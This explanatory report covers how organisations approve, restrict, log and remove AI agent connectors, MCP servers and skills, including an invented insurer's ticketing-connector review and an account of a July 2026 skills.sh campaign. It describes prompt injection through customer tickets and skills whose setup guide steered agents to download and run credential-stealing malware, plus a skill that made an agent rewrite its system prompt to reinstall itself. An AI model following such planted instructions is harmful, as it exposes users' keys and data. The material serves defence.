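Once Dartmouth approves an app, other users can install it without another review unless its scope changes. This saves work, but it applies a decision based on one person's job to everyone. A librarian might request a calendar connector for public events, and a clinic's receptionist might then use it to connect a calendar full of patients' names. Stanford's *Available Connectors for AI Services* reduces some of this risk by setting limits on data. For its School of Medicine, Stanford disables the Zoom, Microsoft 365 and Google connectors, with no exceptions.

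Reviewing a connector again only when its scope changes is also risky if "scope" means just the permissions in the connected account. Among connector changes in 2026, PromptArmor counted about 20 new tools for every new permission scope, so a connector can gain many abilities without triggering a review. An expiry date on approvals would prompt another review, but Dartmouth's published process doesn't include one.

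Dartmouth doesn't usually review the browser add-ins people install, and connector reviews can't prevent every mistake with sensitive data. In May 2026, the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, reported that a chemistry professor had unintentionally released student information to the campus through the college's Claude portal while testing whether Claude could grade work (*‘Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer’*, 2026). A professor could make the same kind of mistake with files they were allowed to open.

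### A ticketing connector with 14 tools

Suppose Larkfield, an invented insurance company, uses Claude's Enterprise plan. Its support team wants Claude to search customers' tickets and help with replies. The tickets are in a system made by Deskline, another invented company, whose connector has 14 tools.

The support manager becomes the owner. The tickets contain names, addresses and some medical details from claims. Larkfield already has a contract with Deskline that covers such data, and the connector's server is on Deskline's own domain. The reviewer then decides on each tool, using the three levels that Anthropic offers administrators:

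| Decision | Tools | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always allow | `search_tickets`, `get_ticket`, `list_comments`, `list_queues`, `list_staff`, `search_articles` | They only read, and support staff can already see what they return |
| Needs approval | `create_ticket`, `add_note`, `update_ticket`, `reply_to_customer` | The team needs them daily, but a mistake changes a record or reaches a customer |
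| Blocked | `delete_ticket` | Nobody can undo it, and the team rarely deletes anything |
| Blocked | `export_tickets` | One call returns thousands of customers' records |
| Blocked | `create_webhook` | It sends every new ticket to an outside address until someone turns it off |
| Blocked | `summarise_thread` | It passes tickets to a second AI service, and Claude can summarise them itself |

Deskline offers separate scopes for reading tickets, reading help articles, changing tickets, deleting them, exporting them and creating webhooks. Larkfield grants the two reading scopes for the trial and plans to add the scope for changing tickets later. It refuses the other three, so Deskline would reject a deletion, export or webhook even if an administrator unblocked the tool by mistake. Scopes can't provide this backup for `summarise_thread`, because it needs only permission to read tickets, which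 Larkfield has granted.

The six reading tools still carry a risk because customers write the tickets. An attacker could submit one with instructions for the agent to collect other customers' details and send them out. Confirming each reply before it is sent blocks the most obvious route. The reviewer also wants to turn off web search for the support team, because a search query can carry data out of the company.

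Claude's custom roles add up, so a member has web search if any of their roles grants it. At Larkfield, the support team still has it through a general staff role. The reviewer finds this with the "View effective role" option and takes the team out of the group that has the general role. The reviewer also sets the four blocks for the whole organisation, because a role can't override organisation-wide blocks.

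The trial gives eight people read-only access for four weeks. Anthropic recommends starting this way and adding write access once a team has demonstrated the need and the person responsible for the data has agreed. During the trial, staff notice that `get_ticket` returns bank details from old claims. Claude has the same access to Deskline as the member using it, so Larkfield hides that field from support staff in Deskline itself. Staff also spend a lot of time copying Claude's notes into tickets by hand, so Larkfield's head of data protection approves the four writing tools and the scope they need.

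The approval lasts 12 months, but any of these events reopens it sooner:

- Deskline requests a new scope or adds a tool that can write, delete or send.
- The server moves to a new address, or another company buys Deskline.
- Deskline starts sharing ticket data with another company.
- Another department wants the connector, such as human resources for staff complaints.
- The support manager leaves and nobody takes over as owner.
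- Someone reports a leak or a serious flaw.

A corrected spelling or a new tool for reading help articles doesn't trigger a full review. Connectors change so often that fully reviewing every change would overwhelm the reviewers.

Larkfield could make nearly the same decisions in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes settings that would let Larkfield enable ten of the actions, let the agent read without asking, and require confirmation for changes. For apps that support it, administrators can also keep all new actions off until someone enables them. If a host has no such setting, someone has to compare the current tool list with the inventory. Google Cloud recommends doing this periodically.

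### What administrators can enforce

Recording a decision in an inventory doesn't stop anyone from connecting an unapproved tool. The main products let administrators enforce their decisions, but each has gaps that let a user bypass them without meaning to break a rule.

| Product | What administrators can control | What users can still do by accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Each tool on a connector, for the organisation or for a role | Use a connector that runs on their own machine |
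| Claude Code | A fixed set of servers, or lists of allowed and denied servers | Add any server, if nobody has changed the default |
| ChatGPT | Apps and, for many of them, individual actions | Keep using a plugin's skills after an administrator disables its app |
| GitHub Copilot | Allowed and denied servers | Use an unapproved server in an editor that doesn't enforce the lists |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Whether a server is available to the organisation's agents | Set up a server outside Agent 365, where administrators can't see it |

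Administrators can also make mistakes with these controls. Anthropic's custom roles affect only members whose role is set to "Custom". Someone still on the ordinary "User" role gets every connector the organisation has enabled, limited only by its organisation-wide settings. In ChatGPT, OpenAI enables apps by default for Business customers but generally leaves new ones off for Enterprise and Edu customers. Enterprise administrators can't limit a skills-only plugin to one role. Once they enable it, other eligible members can use it even if their role shows it as disabled.

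Microsoft's Agent 365 lets administrators manage a company's agents in one place. Blocking an MCP server there blocks it for every user and agent. Microsoft recommends requiring teams to create their own servers through Agent 365, because a server deployed separately bypasses these controls. For agents built in Copilot Studio, administrators can also disable individual actions, according to StackOne's *Best MCP gateway for Microsoft Copilot*.

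Coding agents need particular attention because developers often add servers themselves. A strict policy for Claude Code could look like this (an invented example):

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.deskline.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "notes-server@1.2.3"] }
  ]
}
```

The first setting is easy to forget. Without it, Anthropic's software merges the administrator's allowlist with any list in the user's own settings. A developer who copies a colleague's settings file could allow more servers without realising it.

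The second entry allows one exact command, including its arguments. Claude Code doesn't check the environment variables set for the server, although some of them can change what code the server loads. Corelight found in its own lab that pinning the server's version doesn't pin the versions of its dependencies.

Administrators can also list servers by name, but this isn't a security control because users choose the names and could call any server `github`. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) gives the same warning about Copilot's lists. Copilot blocks a server if it can't verify the configuration, which is safer than allowing it. In August 2026, however, only the Copilot app, its command-line program and VS Code enforced the lists.

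A private registry gives staff a catalogue of approved servers, but it may not stop them from using others. Copilot's older "Registry only" setting checks only the server's name or ID. Users can bypass it by editing a configuration file, so GitHub recommends the newer allowlists.

A mirror stores the approved files as well. *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* describes one that the software company JFrog sells for plugins. It keeps signed versions that nobody can alter and records which machines downloaded each one. Security scanning was planned but not yet available when JFrog introduced the mirror, so a company would have had to scan plugins itself before adding them.

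Central logs can show activity that the other controls miss. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact arguments and the identities involved. In Claude Code, administrators have to turn on a separate setting before the exported records include server and tool names. Detailed logs can contain customers' data, so an organisation needs to restrict who reads them and decide when to delete them.

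A log can't cover an agent that the organisation doesn't know about. The NSA therefore also recommends regular network scans for unauthorised MCP servers. Microsoft provides a "Shadow AI" page that lists devices running the agent OpenClaw, and it offers device policies that help block unapproved agents.

### Who is responsible for what

In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The paper describes security as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers (organisations that provide agents to users), tool providers, outside services and users. The NSA's May 2026 guidance puts more of the work on the organisation that adopts MCP.

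| Party | Frontier Model Forum | NSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Defend models against planted instructions and help others add safeguards | No separate duties |
| Deployer | Sandbox agents, limit their access, monitor them and keep logs where appropriate | Audit server code, keep an inventory, log calls and scan for unauthorised servers |
| Tool provider | Supply tools, with no specific duties listed | Check every input and sign sensitive messages |
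| User | Decide how much access to grant | No separate duties, but hosts often fail to tell users about changes |

The Frontier Model Forum and the NSA differ most on who should vet an outside tool. The Frontier Model Forum describes how some developers direct users to directories of vetted tools and let organisations add others. An organisation can test its additions in a sandbox before giving them real data. The NSA wants organisations to examine server code themselves and prefers local servers for private data.

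The NSA's approach is safer for sensitive work, since even a Verified label in Claude's directory isn't a security audit. But the approach requires people who can review code, and an organisation can't inspect the remote server of a commercial service. For those services, it has to rely on the contract, narrow access scopes and a limited trial.

The Forum's brief sets no specific duties for tool providers. This is a weakness, because only the provider can fix a tool's code or stop a remote server from keeping data. A customer can put some of those duties into its contract, such as requiring the provider to give notice before adding a tool with write access.

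Other guidance mostly addresses the organisations that use tools. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, released *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025). According to SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, the guide's main principles are to understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour, and monitor it continuously. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the Center for Internet Security, also requires signed software and checks on where it came from. Organisations can do these checks only if developers sign their releases.

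Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems in May 2026. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the guidance applies to organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, and that it advises them to start with lower-risk tasks. A company that writes its own MCP server and gives it to staff would have duties in more than one of these roles.

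The Frontier Model Forum considers general security frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, relevant to the systems agents run on. But the Forum points out that the best known, the 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, wasn't designed for today's agents. NIST has asked for information on agent security, and Anthropic replied in March 2026.

### When approval takes too long

A slow review could plausibly make an organisation less safe if staff stop waiting and connect tools another way. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with AI connectors. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the advice organisations give their own staff.

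Trinity College in Connecticut, in *Managing Third‑Party Apps Connected to Trinity Accounts*, suggests considering personal accounts for non-essential apps. This protects the college's accounts as long as nobody copies college data into a personal one, but the college probably wouldn't find out if somebody did. Syracuse University tells staff that local MCP connections in Claude Desktop may be appropriate for some uses it hasn't enabled centrally. It describes these connections as running entirely on the user's machine. But a local server can still send data elsewhere, and Anthropic's central connector permissions don't apply to it.

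Staff can also connect a work account to a personal ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI can block these connections for supported apps if an Enterprise customer verifies its email domain and requests the restriction. Existing connections stay in place, so the organisation has to find and remove them separately.

The most direct remedy is to approve low-risk tools faster. Harvard's *AI Connectors* lists what staff can already use with each AI product, so they may not need to request approval. Syracuse can resolve simple requests within a few business days if the audit report is available. An organisation could approve a read-only connector to public research papers even sooner and use its two weeks to review connectors that handle private records or send messages.

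Organisations that speed up approval shouldn't grant write access by default and restrict it later. Anthropic warns that removing a connector or its write access breaks work people have built on it, so even a justified restriction is likely to meet resistance.

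## Removing a harmful tool and repairing the damage

A platform can remove a harmful tool from its directory within minutes. This stops most new installations, but copies on users' machines keep working, and an attacker can keep using any passwords and keys the tool has stolen. A full response takes eight steps, and no single party can carry out all of them.

| Step | Who can take it | What can still go wrong afterwards |
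| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detect the harm and confirm it | Users, researchers or scanners, then the platform | People keep installing the tool |
| 2. Delist the tool | The registry or directory | Installed copies still run, and other catalogues may still offer the tool |
| 3. Disable installed copies | The host if it has a way to do so, otherwise each administrator or user | Programs that the tool installed elsewhere still run |
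| 4. Revoke its tokens | The connected service, the user or an administrator | The thief still has keys copied from files |
| 5. Rotate (replace) secrets | The owner of each key or password | The thief keeps any data already taken |
| 6. Find out what the tool read or changed | The organisation and the connected services, from their logs | The logs may be incomplete |
| 7. Tell the people affected | The platform, the developer and the organisation | Some people can't be reached |
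| 8. Report to the authorities | Whoever the law makes responsible | – |

Tokens and secrets need separate treatment. A token gives the tool the access that a user granted, and the connected service can cancel it. Secrets are the other keys and passwords the tool could read, such as an SSH key on the same machine, and someone has to replace each one. Cancelling tokens matters even when the host no longer calls a remote server, because a server that holds a token for someone's mailbox can keep reading the mail.

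The registry should also revoke the publisher's upload tokens, or an intruder who has them can publish again. After a security incident, the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the Open VSX registry of editor extensions, decided to shorten the default life of its tokens and make them quicker to revoke.

An organisation should save a copy of the tool and the relevant logs before deleting anything, since it will need them in step 6. It should disable the tool before replacing secrets, because a tool that still runs can steal the new ones. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to write their part of this procedure in advance.

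### The skills.sh campaign

In July 2026, an attacker used skills.sh, the skill marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel, to steal credentials from people who used two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened:

- **2 July:** The attacker registered `getpaperclipp.com`, with a doubled *p*, and copied Paperclip's whole repository into a new GitHub organisation called `getpaperclipai`. The real organisation is `paperclipai`.
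- **5 July:** The copied skills recorded their first installs on skills.sh. They were still identical to the real ones.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code to the Paperclip program in the copied repository, but left the skills alone.
- **11 July:** The attacker put a harmful setup guide in seven of the repository's folders. That day the skills were eighth on the marketplace's trending list.
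- **13 and 20 July:** The attacker published two Python packages with similar malware on PyPI. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one.
- **30 July:** The attacker added a script that ran the malware automatically when someone installed the copied Paperclip program.
- **1–2 August:** Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August and reported them. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours.

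The main skill files described ordinary tasks and contained no harmful commands. They told the agent to open the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide told the agent to download a program from the lookalike domain, run it and delete it. It also called the attacker's copy the only supported version and steered agents away from the real package.

The program searched 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer, or 108 on Windows, for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent whatever it found to the lookalike domain.

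The harmful skills stayed up for 22 days, although researchers had caught the attacker's first PyPI package on 13 July. That package sent stolen data to the same domain that the setup guide used. Searching skills.sh for the domain that day would have found the skills 20 days before Vercel removed them. Marketplaces could run such searches routinely if they shared the addresses they find in malware. The Eclipse Foundation says it exchanges such information with other marketplace operators.

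Spotting a harmful package quickly doesn't end its distribution either. PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July.

### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. Zenity stresses that this figure combines several skills' counters, and that the company doesn't know how many people were affected.

The total appears to count the same installs several times. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. By the end, individual skills showed nearly 300,000 each. The simplest explanation is that most people installed all six at once, so the real number of installations was probably closer to 300,000.

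Even 300,000 installs would not mean 300,000 people, because one developer may install a skill on several machines and an automated system may reinstall it on every run. A script could also have inflated the counters, though Zenity doesn't report any inflation. One skill reached 2,264 installs within three days of the copy being created, which is fast for an unknown publisher.

Not every installation led to theft. Some people installed the skills before 11 July, and the setup guide did harm only if an agent followed it. Zenity recommends treating a machine as compromised if the malware ran on it, and investigating the other installations. It hasn't published how many machines sent data to the attacker.

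### What delisting leaves behind

Suppose a developer at Larkfield, the fictional insurer, installed the Paperclip skills on 15 July. The skills folder would stay on the developer's laptop after Vercel removed the listing. If the developer asked an agent in September to set up Paperclip, the agent would read the same guide and contact the same domain. TechRadar points out that people who installed the skills have to remove them by hand. Zenity warns that other repositories and catalogues may hold copies of the instructions.

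Zenity's advice would lead Larkfield through these checks:

1. Search its inventory and its machines for the named skills and packages.
2. Search its network logs for requests to the lookalike domain. An upload to the address ending in `/feedback` means that data left.
3. Replace every key the laptop could reach, unless Larkfield can rule out that the malware ran.

The malware's upload listed the files it had read, but the connection was encrypted. Ordinary network logs would show that the laptop had sent data, but not what the data contained. Larkfield would therefore have to assume that the malware had stolen every targeted file on the machine, and then check each service for use of the old keys since 15 July.

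Deleting a skill may not remove what the skill installed. Unit 42 found that some ClawHub skills had set up scheduled jobs, which kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. According to The Next Web, Zenity found a skill that told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. If malware has run on a machine, wiping it is safer than deleting the skill's folder.

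Ordinary uninstallation can also be incomplete. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps a plugin's automatically installed dependencies until the user runs a separate `prune` command. If a shared project enables the plugin, choosing "Disable for me" leaves it on for colleagues. Changes made during a session can stay pending, so anyone removing a harmful plugin should restart Claude Code. If the marketplace itself is the problem, it is quicker to remove the marketplace, which uninstalls every plugin that came from it.

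Delisting a remote tool is incomplete too, since Anthropic lets users add unlisted servers as custom connectors.

### What registries and hosts promise

Microsoft makes the clearest public promise to act on installed copies, but the promise covers editor extensions rather than agent tools. Its *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) states that when Microsoft removes a malicious extension for its VS Code editor, the editor uninstalls existing copies and blocks new installations. Microsoft also publishes a list of removals and usually answers a report within one business day.

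Forced removal needs care because a mistake would break a working tool for everyone at once. Microsoft's engineers check automated findings by hand before removing anything. In the first part of 2025, the company reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110. Forced removal also depends on a host that its maker still maintains, unlike Gemini CLI, which Google left unpatched after Plugin4Shell.

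Marketplaces for agent tools mostly make promises about how they handle a tool's listing. ClawHub added a way to report skills after the ClawHavoc campaign, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* limits these reports to unsafe listings and directs people who find a flaw in a skill's code to the skill's publisher. A dangerous skill could stay online if the publisher doesn't reply.

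The skills.sh *Contact* page directs reports of malicious skills to Vercel's disclosure process. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the marketplace hides flagged skills from search and its leaderboard. Someone with a direct link can still reach a flagged skill's page, which shows a warning before installation.

| Platform | Route for reporting a harmful tool | What happens to the listing | Stated commitment on installed copies |
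| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VS Code Marketplace | Link on each extension's page | Removed, and named on a public list | Forced uninstall |
| ClawHub | Button on each skill's page | Held, hidden, quarantined or revoked | None in its moderation guide |
| skills.sh | Vercel's disclosure process | Hidden from search if flagged | None in its audit announcement |
| Official MCP registry | None named in its moderation policy | Marked "deleted", with the details still readable | None in its moderation policy |
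| Anthropic's directory | Developers must accept vulnerability reports | Anthropic may remove it at any time | None in its directory terms |
| OpenAI's directory | Its terms describe reporting for GPTs and Business Agents, not for apps | OpenAI may remove it at any time | None in its developer or service terms |

The Model Context Protocol registry deletes an entry by changing its status. Catalogues that copied the entry "may then remove" the server, but any that never recheck the status will keep offering the malware.

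None of the agent-tool policies in the table promises to notify everyone who installed a harmful tool. A company may do more than it promises, and a host can in principle stop calling a remote server for all its users, but an organisation can't base its plans on practices the company hasn't stated. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests asking a marketplace how quickly it removes malicious tools and how it alerts users.

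Some platforms would find it harder than others to notify users of a removal. A host knows which accounts have connected a service, so it can email their owners. Skills.sh doesn't require a login, so Vercel may not know whom to contact. Its command-line program could instead compare installed skills with a list of removed skills and warn the user the next time it runs.

Organisations have more control over tools they distribute themselves. If an organisation turns off Skills in Claude, Anthropic also removes the skills and plugins that had synced to its members' copies of Claude Code. Turning off Skills to remove one harmful skill therefore removes the good ones too.

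### Reporting duties in the EU

Until recently, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to disclose a flaw (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). That changed in the European Union on 11 September 2026, when the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect. The Act's full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

According to Sorena, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. One notification goes to both a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ITCKO's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*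 adds that the national team can pass information to the authorities that supervise products on the market.

Whether this covers a particular agent tool depends on how its developer supplies it:

- A local MCP server that a company sells in the EU is a software product, so the duties very probably apply.
- A remote server is less certain. The law covers "remote data processing solutions", as Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* notes, but mainly as part of a product. A server offered purely as an online service may fall outside it.
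- A free skill from a volunteer probably falls outside the law, which is aimed at commercial supply. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says that open-source software stewards, the organisations that support such projects, will report "once applicable".

The host application is also software, so its maker may have to report a flaw in it that attackers are actively exploiting. A flaw that researchers have only demonstrated doesn't count as actively exploited. Plugin4Shell, for example, probably would not have qualified on the published evidence.

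The reporting duties would have done little against the skills.sh campaign, even if they had applied in July. The attacker made the copied skills and would not have reported them, and the real Paperclip had no flaw to disclose. The law is more useful when an intruder hijacks an honest company's tool, because the company then has a legal reason to disclose the hijacking within a day, while users can still replace their keys.

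Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses personal data must generally also tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Larkfield could therefore have to report the breach before it knows exactly which files left the laptop.

### What the directories' terms say about liability

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms place most of the responsibility on developers. Anthropic requires a developer to keep a channel open for vulnerability reports and investigate them with reasonable care. The developer must also cover claims against Anthropic that arise from the software. Anthropic may test or remove a listed tool but accepts no duty to monitor it.

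OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* similarly make developers "solely responsible" for their apps and require them to tell OpenAI promptly about any vulnerability or breach they discover. Developers must also cover third-party claims against OpenAI, while OpenAI limits its own total liability under those terms to $100.

Users accept OpenAI's *Service terms*, which make them "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps and say that they use apps at their own risk. If a poisoned app makes ChatGPT send a customer list to a stranger, the developer is solely responsible for the app, the user is solely responsible for the action, and OpenAI has disclaimed responsibility for the data once the app has it.

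The service terms also state that OpenAI has not "developed or verified" third-party apps. This fits poorly with a directory that displays verified publishers' names and has a team to review submissions. OpenAI presumably means it doesn't vouch for the apps, but someone who sees a verified name could reasonably expect more.

A court may not enforce all of these clauses. OpenAI's limits apply only as far as the law permits. Its developer terms also require private arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, although developers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days. Disputes between OpenAI and its developers are therefore less likely to produce public rulings on how the terms divide responsibility.

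### Who should be responsible

The case for holding the developer responsible is that the developer wrote the tool and is often the only one who can fix it. Liability gives an honest company a reason to test its code and protect its accounts, but it does much less against an attacker. The skills.sh attacker's GitHub account had no public activity before 2 July, so its promise to pay for damage would have been worthless. Strict liability could also drive away volunteers, who earn nothing from their tools and can't afford a lawsuit.

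A platform usually has more money than a volunteer, can protect many users at once, and influences what they install. Skills.sh put the harmful skills on its trending list, which made them look popular and safe. But if a platform were liable for every harmful tool, including remote servers whose code it can't see, it might admit tools only from large companies. Making it liable only for tools it had reviewed could be worse, because it could avoid liability by reviewing fewer tools.

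The organisation that deploys an agent chooses the tool, knows which data is sensitive and controls what the agent can reach. If Larkfield let an agent run new skills on a laptop that held the keys to its customer database, Larkfield made the theft much more damaging. But an organisation relies on others to tell it that a tool has become harmful, and an individual user has no security team to investigate.

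Responsibility should depend on what each party could have done. Developers should be responsible for their code and for telling others promptly about a breach, and organisations for the access they grant. A platform should be responsible for how it handles reports, for disabling the copies it can reach and for telling the people who installed them. It can do all this without seeing a developer's hidden code. By this standard, Vercel responded well to Zenity's report by removing the skills within 12 hours, but it also needed to warn the people who had already installed them.
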